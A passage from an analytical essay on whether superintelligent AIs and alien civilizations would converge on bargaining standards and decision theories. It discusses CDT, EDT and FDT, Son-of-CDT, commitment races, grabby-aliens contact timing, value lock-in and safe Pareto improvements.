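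It is a weaker reason to expect demands to match exactly. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2013 essay proposed Nash's product as the galactic standard, on the grounds that no other reasonable formula is unaffected by the choice of units. But Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is also unaffected. The incentives Yudkowsky describes encourage each party to adopt whichever standard others hold. If one part of the universe follows Nash and another follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, nobody has a reason to switch until the two meet. Current AI models don't have a single standard either. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, found that language models playing the ultimatum game sometimes keep as much as they can, sometimes divide the money much as people do, and sometimes give away well over half.

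Differences in strength make symmetry harder to apply. In the earlier case, A would win a war nine times in ten, and war is worth 70 to A and −10 to B. An equal split of the 100 units is the simplest symmetric deal, but A would rather fight than accept it. Nash's rule, which takes the value of war into account, gives A 90 units, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives it about 87. Although these figures are close, if A demands 90 and B thinks 87 is fair for A, B has to refuse about one time in seven to make the demand unprofitable, because A doesn't lose much by fighting. The two sides would also have to agree on the odds of winning before they could apply either rule.

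If two civilizations both care about impartiality, their demands will probably differ by a few units rather than by most of the prize. With Yudkowsky's stepping-down procedure, they would lose little over a gap that small. If they can only accept or fight, even a small gap could start a war.

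## Do all paths of self-improvement end in the same decision theory?

Two exact copies in mirrored positions can avoid a clash if each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't let an agent reason this way, so whether two superintelligences can use their similarity to avoid conflict depends partly on their decision theories. An AI might start with a decision theory its makers picked or one that training happened to produce, but the starting theory wouldn't matter if self-improvement eventually led every AI to the same one.

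### The dilemma with a copy

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A and B each get 50 units if both keep the peace and 30 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 60 and the other gets nothing. Now suppose B is an exact copy of A in another room, running the same code on the same inputs. They can't communicate, and neither cares what happens to the other.

A CDT agent asks what each act would cause. Its choice has no effect on the other room, so it assigns some fixed probability *p* to the copy's keeping the peace. Attacking is then worth

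60*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 + 30*p*,

and keeping the peace is worth 50*p*. Attacking comes out ahead by 30 − 20*p*, which is at least 10 whatever *p* is. The copy reasons identically, so both attack and get 30.

An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) asks what it should expect if it learns that it has chosen a certain act. Let *r* be the probability that the copy does the same as it does. Keeping the peace is worth 50*r*, and attacking is worth

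30*r* + 60(1 − *r*) = 60 − 30*r*.

Peace is better whenever *r* is above 3/4. With an exact copy, *r* is 1, so the agent compares 50 with 30 and chooses peace.

An agent using functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision procedure. A and its copy run the same procedure, so both get 50 if the output is peace and 30 if it is an attack. An FDT agent therefore keeps the peace too.

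EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with an exact copy, so this case can't decide between them. DiGiovanni makes this point in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* against people who think an agent controls everything that runs its algorithm. They may feel sure that they should cooperate with the copy, but an EDT agent who rejects their view of control would also cooperate.

EDT and FDT can disagree when choices are correlated for some reason other than shared reasoning. Suppose A and B run different code on chips from the same factory, and a flaw in some batches makes machines more likely to attack. If A doesn't know whether its chips are flawed, then under EDT an attack by A is evidence that B's chips are flawed too. Under FDT, this correlation doesn't affect A's choice, because the two machines don't share a procedure. If A can inspect its chips before choosing, the disagreement disappears,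 because its choice then provides no new evidence about the batch.

The two theories also differ on how to respond to a threat that has already been made. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1 or be ruined. Under CDT, the person should pay. The same is true under EDT, because once the threat has been made, people who pay do better than people who don't. Under FDT, the person should refuse, because a blackmailer who foresaw a refusal would probably not have made the threat. Schwarz thinks this is insane advice for someone already facing the threat, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

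He also argues that FDT is unfinished. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't in fact give, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what else would then be different. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. CDT has gaps too, since its supporters disagree about how to calculate what an act would cause. A superintelligence would have to complete either theory before adopting it, and two superintelligences might complete it differently.

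### What a CDT agent turns itself into

The online essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that any sufficiently powerful AI built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains why CDT itself can recommend this. In his example, twenty players each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each player gets $38 (19 × $2) if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes.

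Suppose a CDT agent learns that someone will make 19 copies of it tonight, and that it will play against them tomorrow. If it doesn't change itself first, it and the copies will all take the $5, because by then none of them can affect what the others choose. But if it turns itself into an agent that gives before the copying starts, the copies will give too. It can then expect $38 instead of $5, so under CDT it should change.

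The agent can prepare for all such situations at once by adopting a general rule to do, from now on, whatever it would have committed itself to today. Yudkowsky and others call the resulting agent Son-of-CDT. It cooperates with other agents only where adopting the rule today can affect what they do.

This leads to odd behavior. Suppose an AI rewrites itself as Son-of-CDT on Monday, and two rivals plan to treat it however they predict it will treat them. One rival scans its code on Tuesday. The other scanned its code on Sunday and worked out exactly what Monday's rewrite would produce, so both base their predictions on the same code. Son-of-CDT does not attack the first rival, because the rewrite affected what that rival saw. It attacks the second, because nothing it did on Monday could change a scan from Sunday.

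Son-of-CDT treats another civilization's bargaining policy as a fixed fact if Monday's rewrite couldn't have causally affected it, even if the policy was chosen after the rewrite. A civilization a million light-years away, for example, can't be affected by the rewrite for a million years. During that time, it could work out from theory how AIs of this kind behave and settle its policy. Many of the civilizations that Son-of-CDT eventually meets could be in this position.

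EDT agents also have reason to rewrite themselves, but they turn into something different. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an almost perfect record tells a player that 18 of the other 19 players will take the $5. The player would now get $2 by giving and $7 by taking, and their own choice is no longer much evidence of what the others will do, so an EDT agent takes the money. If the postal worker tells everyone the same kind of thing, everyone takes the money, and they all end up worse off than if they hadn't been told.

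Before it hears the prediction, an EDT agent that expects this situation will commit to giving, because its commitment is evidence that similar players are making the same one. A CDT agent has no such reason to commit, since its commitment wouldn't cause anyone else's. Both agents improve themselves by their own standards, but they end up with different successors. Yudkowsky remarked in 2018 that decision theory has multiple fixed points, meaning theories that an agent has no reason to leave once it has reached them.

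The timing of a rewrite can matter too. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An EDT agent that rewrites itself before learning how the coin landed will commit to paying, because this is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

on average. If it first considers the matter after seeing tails, it will keep its $100. So two AIs that start with the same theory can end up with different policies because one of them learned something earlier.

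### The $9.99 argument

In a 2018 Facebook discussion, Yudkowsky argued that an agent using logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT, could take almost everything from a CDT agent and from anything the CDT agent builds. In his example, the two play an ultimatum game over $10, in which the CDT agent proposes a split and the FDT-style agent responds.

1. The FDT-style agent predicts that the CDT agent will treat its policy as fixed and make the best of it. It therefore adopts a policy of refusing anything below $9.99.
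2. The CDT agent knows about this policy. It can offer $5 and get nothing, or offer $9.99 and keep a cent, so it offers $9.99.
3. The CDT agent sees the problem in advance and considers building a successor that never offers more than $5. But it expects the FDT-style agent to refuse low offers from the successor as well, and it sees no way for the successor's design to change this. A stubborn successor would get nothing, while a compliant one would get a cent.
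4. It builds the compliant one, which is what the FDT-style agent had predicted.

The CDT agent can understand all of this and still not escape. An FDT agent in its place would reason that if its procedure gives in, others will foresee this and demand $9.99. If its procedure refuses, they won't profit from the demand and have little reason to make it.

An alien superintelligence could use the same method on a larger scale by rewriting itself to start a war with any AI descended from a CDT agent unless that AI hands over 99% of its resources. The threat is weaker in the dispute over 100 units, where war is worth 30 to each side. The CDT descendant prefers war to anything less than 30, so the alien could get only about 69, leaving the descendant 31.

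If the argument is sound, it counts against the idea that all superintelligences end up equally good at bargaining. It doesn't yet show that they would fight, because a civilization that always gives in may become poor but stays at peace.

Michael Cohen, debating Yudkowsky, put the chance that an aligned superintelligence using causal decision theory (CDT) would turn out well at more than 99%. He asked why the first AI couldn't work this out and replace itself with something unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky replied that having time doesn't help, because the CDT agent expects a future rival to ignore whatever replacement the agent builds.

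Cohen then asked how the rival would decide who counts as a descendant. If every agent created after the first CDT agent counts, the rival would have to bully almost everyone, since some humans have already followed CDT. It would even have to bully an FDT agent whose human designer had an ancestor who followed CDT. If instead the rival treats some kind of new agent fairly, the CDT agent will build an agent of that kind.

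Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would all tend to build, so a rival can recognize it. Cohen objected that what a CDT agent builds should depend on which adversaries it expects to meet. His objection seems strong. If the rival looks only at how an agent now behaves, a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to build one that behaves like an FDT agent. To keep its advantage, the rival has to treat agents differently based on their ancestry, refusing $5 even from a CDT agent's descendant that will never offer more. The rival loses nothing by this if no CDT agent ever builds such a descendant, but if one does, the rival gets nothing from that descendant.

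Cohen's other objection was that the first superintelligence could prevent rivals from being built. That might work on one planet, but not against a civilization that developed around another star.

Linda Linsefors pointed out that the rival also has to know the other agent's history. A descendant of a CDT agent could hide its origins or pretend to have used FDT all along. Suppose an FDT-style AI meets a stranger and believes with probability *d* that it descends from a CDT agent. If it demands 69 units, a CDT descendant gives in, but anyone else fights. The demand is worth

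69*d* + 30(1 − *d*) = 30 + 39*d*,

compared with 50 for an even split. It pays only if *d* is above about 51%. When most strangers use FDT, CDT descendants can hide among them and get fair deals. But when most strangers descend from CDT agents, the FDT-style AI makes the demand, and if the stranger turns out to be another FDT agent, they go to war. Here, a difference in decision theories does lead to fighting, because one side is wrong about which theory the other uses.

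An AI might find it hard to learn where an unfamiliar AI came from. One suggestion is that a powerful enough AI could deduce the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, then simulate history up to the moment the other AI was created. But quantum events seem random, and a simulation that covered every possible history wouldn't show the AI which history it was in.

The victim also has to be able to believe the threat. If the CDT agent has to supply a tamper-proof device on which the alien demonstrates its code, the agent knows about the demonstration beforehand and can change itself while that can still affect what the alien does. The $9.99 argument is therefore most dangerous to the agent when the alien settled its policy where the agent could not causally influence it, and can later prove that it did.

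### Is a decision theory more like a value or a belief?

In a later online discussion, Eli Tyre asked why the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, had wanted to solve decision theory before anyone built a superintelligence. Its researchers expected the first self-improving AI to have many flawed parts and to find and replace them. Tyre didn't see why the AI's decision theory would be an exception.

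One participant answered that decision theories are probably more like values than beliefs about the world. Intelligent beings can settle a disagreement about a planet's mass by measuring it, but they have no similar way to settle what to want. The participant saw no reason to expect agreement on decision theory either, and gave the different successors of CDT and EDT agents as an example.

Another participant found this extremely unlikely, and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their own copies. The first replied that CDT agents would modify themselves to do that, but would behave differently from modified EDT agents in other cases. The second accepted that convergence wouldn't be complete, but pointed out that beliefs don't converge completely either.

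Suppose one AI starts by giving a 1% chance that a coin is weighted to land heads nine times in ten, and another gives it a 60% chance. After a thousand tosses they will almost certainly agree. A third AI that starts at exactly zero will never change its mind, however many heads it sees. Beliefs therefore converge within classes of starting points. The second participant expects decision theories to do the same. He or she also guesses that all the minds anyone builds will fall into one class, but is not confident of this because nobody has studied the question properly.

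The comparison with the third AI may favor the first participant more than it seems to. A CDT agent gives weight only to causal connections between its choice and another agent's, and no observation forces it to count other kinds. It can watch FDT agents prosper for a million years and still conclude that they were lucky in what others had predicted about them.

Convergence would be easier to defend if decision theory were like arithmetic. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who ran an early version of the game with twenty players, compared them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who all get 39 if they work it out properly. If the game likewise has one rational choice, every rational player will find it and know that the others have too. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity between the players, because in practice nobody assures them that they are all rational in the same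 sense. Two agents that complete FDT in different ways could each believe that they had reasoned correctly.

Wei Dai worries less about an AI settling on CDT or Son-of-CDT than about subtler errors. For example, an AI might fall behind in a commitment race by simulating another agent for too long, which gives that agent a reason to commit to accepting only a deal that favors itself. An AI whose decision theory is excellent on paper could still weaken its bargaining position by thinking about the wrong thing first.

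In 2019, Dai suggested that an AI should use its superhuman computing power for philosophy before applying any decision theory that humans had given it, because that theory might have a flaw that others could exploit. Yudkowsky had expressed the opposite view in 2012. He doubted that people could build an AI to answer a philosophical question they couldn't answer themselves, and compared the idea to a program that needs a thousand years of computer time to solve the problem of free will. He thought such questions are hard mainly because no procedure is known to give the right answer.

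Both views cast doubt on the premise that superintelligences will find and correct their early mistakes. An AI can check a new engine by running it, but to check a new decision theory it needs a standard of success, and different decision theories may supply different standards. Dai's approach might still work if AIs can get better at philosophy without already having the right decision theory, but it doesn't guarantee that two AIs doing philosophy separately will reach the same answer.

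### Would competition pick a winner?

Even if reflection doesn't lead all agents to the same decision theory, competition might eliminate all but one theory, because agents with worse theories could lose resources to agents with better ones.

The usual evidence that CDT would lose is Newcomb's problem. A player can take one closed box or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box average $990,000. Players who take both average

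$1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already in them. People who take one box often challenge CDT's defenders to explain why, if they are so rational, they end up with less money.

Philosophers haven't found the question decisive. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favored taking both boxes and 20% favored taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both. The standard defense of taking both is that the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

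Schwarz adds that which agent does better depends on how one measures success. If both boxes are transparent and a player can see the million, a CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and an FDT agent with $1,000,000. FDT does better only if one also counts how often each agent finds a full box. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this, as an engineer would when choosing a theory for a machine's whole lifetime. But the engineer's choice then depends on the environment, and the engineer should install CDT in a world where someone offered terrible options to FDT agents and splendid ones to CDT agents.

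He also describes a case in which FDT agents do worse without anyone punishing them. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, which makes him miserable. A CDT agent in his position has no children and a better life.

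Competition between civilizations doesn't obviously favor FDT either, even if we measure success by wealth because whoever controls more resources controls more of the future. As Schwarz notes, it is uncontroversial that someone who can bind themselves to taking one box before the prediction is made should do so. CDT agents that expect to meet predictors will therefore bind themselves in advance and become just as rich as FDT agents. They can do the same in cases involving threats or programs that read each other. Competition selects on behavior, and in all these cases a well-prepared CDT agent behaves like an FDT agent.

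Unusual preferences can have the same effect. If A cares about its copy's share as much as its own, it values mutual peace at 100 and every other result at 60, so it can't do better by attacking, even if it follows CDT. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. Evolution may have favored such agents over agents with a different theory of choice.

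The theories still differ in cases involving agents whose choices were fixed earlier or are out of reach, and in many of these cases competition does little to favor one theory over another. Suppose two civilizations that can never meet each do something the other would value. Each may get more of what it wants in the universe as a whole, but neither gains resources it could use to outgrow its neighbors.

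Some kinds of training even push agents toward CDT and leave them worse off. Suppose a learning agent plays the prisoner's dilemma every day against an opponent that tries to predict its move and match it. At first both keep the peace and get 50 each. Occasionally the agent attacks at random to learn what happens. The opponent can't predict these random attacks, so each one earns the agent 60, and it learns to attack more often, as a CDT agent would. The opponent then learns to expect attacks and attacks too, until both get only 30.

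Competition should therefore eliminate decision theories that do badly in common situations, such as trade, repeated dealings and threats from neighbors. It seems much less able to settle how an AI should treat a stranger whose policy was fixed before the two could affect each other, because a civilization may face that situation only a few times, with no earlier losers to learn from.

### Sharing a theory without sharing a procedure

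Even if every superintelligence adopted functional decision theory (FDT), two of them could still clash, because their decision procedures could differ in starting beliefs, attitudes to risk and shortcuts in calculation.

Take the 60/40 game, where asking for 40 is best if the chance of being mirrored is above one in three. Suppose A and B both use FDT, but each puts that chance at only 20% and otherwise expects the other to ask for 40. Asking for 60 is then worth

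0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = 54

to each of them, compared with 50 for asking for 40. Both ask for 60 and go to war. They did in fact make the same choice for the same reasons, so each badly underestimated how alike they were.

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives AIs little help in judging whether another agent's decision procedure is the same as their own. One AI might count the two procedures as the same only if it could prove that they always give the same output. Another might be satisfied if they agreed in most of the cases it had tested. Neither would be misapplying FDT, because the theory doesn't yet include a rule for deciding when two procedures are the same.

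Differences between procedures aren't always harmful, though. When A and B each thought there was a 60% chance that the other would ask for 40, both asked for 60 and fought. If B had been so cautious that it considered only the worst case, it would have compared the 30 it might get by asking for 60 with the 40 it would get by asking for 40, and asked for 40. Their demands would then have added up to 100, and they would have avoided a fight, with A getting 60.

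## Could early choices still bind a civilization at first contact?

Two AIs that start with the same decision theory can end up with different policies because one of them rewrote itself slightly earlier. Such an accident matters at first contact only if its effects last until then, so the argument depends partly on how long it takes for first contact to happen.

### How long until contact?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the best-known estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand in every direction at the same constant speed, visibly change the space they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. New ones arise only in space that no grabby civilization controls yet.

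The model assumes that life must get through several hard steps before it can produce such a civilization. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *T* is roughly proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times Earth's chance of producing advanced life.

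Most advanced life should therefore appear far in the future, on planets that outlast Earth, which makes humanity look surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a species like humanity has to arise before then or not at all. They estimate how often such civilizations appear by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin, and how fast they expand from the fact that astronomers see no huge altered regions in the sky. Slow civilizations would probably be visible, but one that spreads at more than half the speed of light arrives soon after its own light, so few observers see one before it arrives.

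The table shows how long humanity's descendants would wait to meet another grabby civilization, if they become one themselves. The power is the *n* in *T*ⁿ, adjusted for regions larger than a planet. The researchers' middle estimate is 6.

| Assumptions | 1% chance within | 25% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
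| Power of 12, three-quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

In the model by Hanson and colleagues, each civilization would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies by first contact. The model doesn't cover what happens next, but they mention war and peaceful borders as possibilities.

Other researchers dispute the assumptions. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans appeared fairly soon after conditions on Earth allowed it. Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this doesn't explain why the great changes in the history of life came at roughly equal intervals, or why about the same length of time remains before Earth becomes uninhabitable.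 Hard steps would produce that pattern. Without them, something else must also explain why the universe looks empty. If the main obstacle lies between humanity's present level and expansion through space, contact could be much rarer than the table suggests.

A 2022 extension of the model found that whether humanity's descendants would meet other grabby civilizations also depends on how people should reason from their own existence. One principle favors theories that imply many observers in humanity's position, and it makes it almost certain that there are others to meet. Another principle favors theories that make humanity's position typical among civilizations, and it gives about an 85% chance that there are none within reach. But if planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life, even the second principle suggests that others probably exist, because humanity would otherwise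 be strangely early.

### What a long wait can repair

If contact happens at all, it will probably be hundreds of millions of years from now. Even six million years is more than a thousand times as long as recorded history. By then, a superintelligence should have found every mistake it can find by thinking. A reader of *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* similarly argued against studying alien values today, on the grounds that a superintelligence descended from humans will be much better than people at inferring what aliens are likely to want.

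But a long wait doesn't give a civilization any practice against the opponent it will meet. Suppose A and B start a billion light-years apart and begin expanding towards each other at the same moment, each at half the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, they meet after a billion years. A's frontier first sees B after about 667 million years, so two-thirds of the wait passes before A has any direct evidence about B. At 99% of the speed of light, they meet after about 505 million years, and A's frontier first sees B only 2.5 million years before they meet.

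That is still plenty of time for a superintelligence to think, but the probes at the frontier have to do the thinking themselves. If the frontier moves at 99% of the speed of light, nothing that A's home world sends after the first 5 million years can reach it before contact. The probes must rely on the policy they left with, on early updates, or on their own judgment. If A worries that their judgment will drift over hundreds of millions of years, it has a reason to commit them to a policy before they leave.

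### How a mistake could outlive its maker

Ordinary inertia wouldn't preserve a bad policy for 500 million years. If a civilization had a 1% chance of abandoning the policy in each million years, the chance of the policy lasting that long would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. To last, a policy needs something that actively prevents change.

An irrevocable commitment is designed to bind a civilization even if it changes its mind, so one made early would still hold at first contact. Suppose A builds a machine that will fight anyone who offers A less than 65 of the 100 units. If A later realizes that other civilizations have probably built similar machines, it will want to switch off its own, but it deliberately made that impossible.

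A policy can also persist if two rivals build a joint successor to carry out their treaty. If the treaty contains a foolish rule for dealing with outsiders, the successor will follow it, and the rivals may already have handed over the weapons they would need to stop it.

Sometimes the AI won't regard the policy as a mistake. Clifton describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept any deal but the one they prefer. If two of them prefer different deals, they fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. A decision theory can last for a similar reason. Son-of-CDT, the agent that a causal decision theorist turns itself into, may see no reason to change again.

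In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects that people and AIs will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. Some may then choose preferences that include a desire not to change them. One of his examples is someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire.

MacAskill also describes how AI could make an institution last, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and army. It could store copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident destroys them all. As the working AIs learn and change, the government could reload a stored copy of the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison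 and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

The government could secure its power for millions of years in stages. It might secure 10 years, use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling and the government has a 99% chance of surviving each one, it has about a 77% chance of surviving the first 26, which add up to about 670 million years.

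This calculation assumes that the risk of losing power falls steeply over time. MacAskill gives several reasons why it might. Rulers may no longer die of old age, there may be no surprising technologies left to discover, and a world government would have no competitors. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, even competitors may be unable to take each other's territory. These conditions would also let bad bargaining habits persist, because a civilization would seldom meet anyone who could exploit them.

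In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so we don't need to ask whether it could dominate forever. This does little to support the claim that civilizations would become equally good at bargaining, since a bad bargaining policy can cause harm if it lasts until the aliens arrive.

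A better reply is that a civilization can fix its values without fixing how it bargains. MacAskill is mainly concerned with values. A constitution that requires an AI to fill space with cathedrals can leave it free to learn the best way to acquire building sites, and the people who wrote the constitution would want it to learn. An enforced constitution threatens convergence in bargaining only if somebody writes a bargaining rule into it, or if the values themselves contain one, such as a duty never to negotiate with unbelievers.

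### Why binding choices might come early

A patient AI could study bargaining for a million years before committing to anything. Clifton explains why the first powerful AIs might not wait if several emerge on one planet. They may be able to start devastating wars before they can inspect each other's workings, design trustworthy successors or foresee conflicts. They may also fall behind their rivals while they develop these abilities.

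Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, war is worth 30 to each, and there is currently a 25% chance that they will fight. If they would otherwise split the units equally, A expects

0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 30 = 45.

A could spend a year making itself transparent, which would prevent the war and give it 50. But B might use that year to gain a decisive lead, and A would then get only 10. If the probability of this is *d*, waiting is worth

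50(1 − *d*) + 10*d* = 50 − 40*d*.

A should wait only if *d* is below 1/8. If the chance of falling behind is 15%, A does better to accept a 25% chance of war.

Human rulers could be in a similar hurry. MacAskill expects a period of very rapid technological change to give them strong reasons to secure their power, at least temporarily, against new weapons and new ideologies. He also thinks space settlement could begin surprisingly soon afterwards. The sun's energy output over a few minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The first probes might therefore leave with a bargaining policy written during a few hectic decades, though later messages could overtake them and deliver a better one.

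### Are developers better placed than their AIs?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, the researcher Stefan Torges argues against relying on later, wiser AIs to make the choices that could last, because those AIs could face "incompatibility problems all the way down". Suppose two AIs use different standards for dividing things and try to agree on a common one. Any standard they choose will favor one of them, so they have to bargain over the choice, and they have no agreed standard for that either.

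Developers may avoid the problem because they know less than their AIs will. Suppose one standard would give A 60 units and B 40, while another would do the reverse. Each AI will know which standard it prefers once it is running, but years earlier the developers may not know which standard will favor whose AI. Each developer then expects 50 units on average from either standard, and would rather agree on either than risk a war worth 30. They only have to choose the same one, which they can do by talking. Torges adds that most people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, which should make developers more eager to prevent a catastrophe than to win the larger share.

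Torges thinks clashes are more likely between AIs that different groups develop separately, because training usually teaches a system to get along with the partners it trains with. As a loose human parallel, he cites research in which Western university students playing the ultimatum game offered 42% to 48% on average, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with members of other cultures than with members of their own. Torges considers this weak evidence, since simple distrust of strangers could explain it.

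Developers could train their AIs to bargain in compatible ways or build a single AI together, but Torges doesn't assume they will do either. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its choices. In a close race, each may settle on a design before seeing the other's. If they release a series of systems, each may hold out for the arrangement it prefers, hoping the other will give way next time.

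Developers on different planets can't hold these talks, but their ignorance could still help. A civilization that has never met another doesn't know whether it will be the stronger or the weaker side. Before it finds out, it can adopt a policy of modest demands, which would protect it in some meetings and leave it with less in others. If each civilization commits early to asking for no more than 45 units out of 100, their demands will be compatible even if they reached that figure by different reasoning, and this would make peace more likely.

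### Deals that can't wait

People who worry about lock-in often advise putting off major agreements until everyone has had time to reflect. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for some exceptions, because certain deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain, just as a homeowner can't buy insurance against a lightning strike that has already happened.

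In the essay's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could agree now to take 5,000 each. Suppose each country cares about how many times its resources multiply, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed

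√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units,

and the deal gives it fifty times that.

If they wait, one country may pull ahead. A country with probability *p* of winning values the gamble at 10,000ᵖ units. Once *p* exceeds about 0.92, this is more than the 5,000 units it would get from an equal split, so it will refuse one. Once it has won, it has no selfish reason to share anything.

These gains come from the countries' dislike of risk. An AI that valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal. It would have a reason to sign only if it expected the contest to use up resources. The example is therefore a better argument for early deals between human governments than between AIs indifferent to risk.

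Enforcing the deal may also require lasting commitments. Forethought suggests that each country could give AI systems the power to retaliate against breaches, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. This resembles Dead Hand, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, except that the AIs could match their response to the size of the breach. The other country would still have to verify what the AIs would do. A mistake in the AIs' instructions could be as hard to undo as any other irrevocable threat.

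The essay proposes several safeguards. The countries could agree only on resources they expect to use within 20 years and negotiate again later, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. The parties could let a future AI cancel a deal if the AI finds that they badly misjudged the terms when they signed. Governments could limit how much of their future resources private individuals may sign away in deals with each other, perhaps to 10%. But under a temporary treaty, both countries may race to be in the stronger position when it expires.

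The essay's author is unsure whether a deal between great powers could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not. The argument for trying is that the effects of delay can also be irreversible. If a country refuses to commit itself until it knows more, its rival may win first.

### Threats against strangers and rules for rivals

An AI has much less reason to make early commitments against aliens than against rivals on its own planet. Suppose an AI, A, commits today to demanding 65 units from anyone it meets. No alien can see this commitment yet, so it can't persuade any of them to ask for less, and A loses nothing by cancelling it if it still can. A could instead wait to commit until it first detects another civilization at its frontier, when it would know far more.

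A wise early AI would therefore keep its options open, including the freedom to adopt better ways to limit the damage when negotiations fail. Clifton suggests preparing a manual for overseers of early AIs on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage.

This argument is more complicated if the aliens can predict A's commitments. They might work out from theory that AIs like A commit themselves early to demanding 65, and ask for only 35. A might then want to commit itself before learning too much about the aliens, for the reasons that drive commitment races. But if A would later recognize its commitment as reckless and cancel it, a good predictor would expect that too. To benefit, A would have to make the commitment irrevocable while it still knew almost nothing about whom it would meet.

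A commitment against rivals at home can affect aliens even if nobody had aliens in mind. A threat against one named rival stops mattering when that rival disappears, but an AI in a hurry might instead adopt a general rule, such as fighting anyone who demands more than half of a disputed resource. If the rule is irrevocable, it will still apply when the AI's descendants meet another civilization 500 million years later.

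Peaceful agreements can cause similar trouble. Suppose the United States and China guarantee each other half of everything that Earth's descendants can reach, and build an AI to enforce the guarantee. An alien civilization then arrives on the American side and claims 40% of the space there. If the United States bears the whole loss, the split is no longer equal, and if the two countries share it, China has to hand over some of its stars. An AI with no authority to allow either might have to refuse a deal that both countries would have preferred to war. The countries could avoid this by including a clause about outsiders in the original treaty, which should be easy to agree on because neither knows yet whose half the aliens will reach first.

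## Can bargainers make failed negotiations cheap instead?

Suppose early commitments do last, and A and B meet with demands of 60 units each. How much this conflict matters depends on what happens when their talks fail. If they go to war, each ends up with 30. If failure instead left each with 49, they could disagree about fairness forever and lose almost nothing. Superintelligences might then all do about equally well in disputes, even if their demands never became compatible.

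Yudkowsky's stepping-down procedure makes failed negotiations less harmful, but it also makes high demands more tempting. Researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the harm from failure while each side still bargains as if failure were as harmful as before. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) because it leaves no party worse off, whatever the parties' original strategies were.

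### What makes an improvement safe

An agreement to split the 100 units equally wouldn't be safe in this sense. Suppose A and B each think there is an 80% chance that the other will ask for 40. Each then expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 from asking for 60, so both turn down 50, even though they may be about to fight.

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces SPIs with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or hold back, and whether to raise an army. Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. If both then demand the desert, they go to war.

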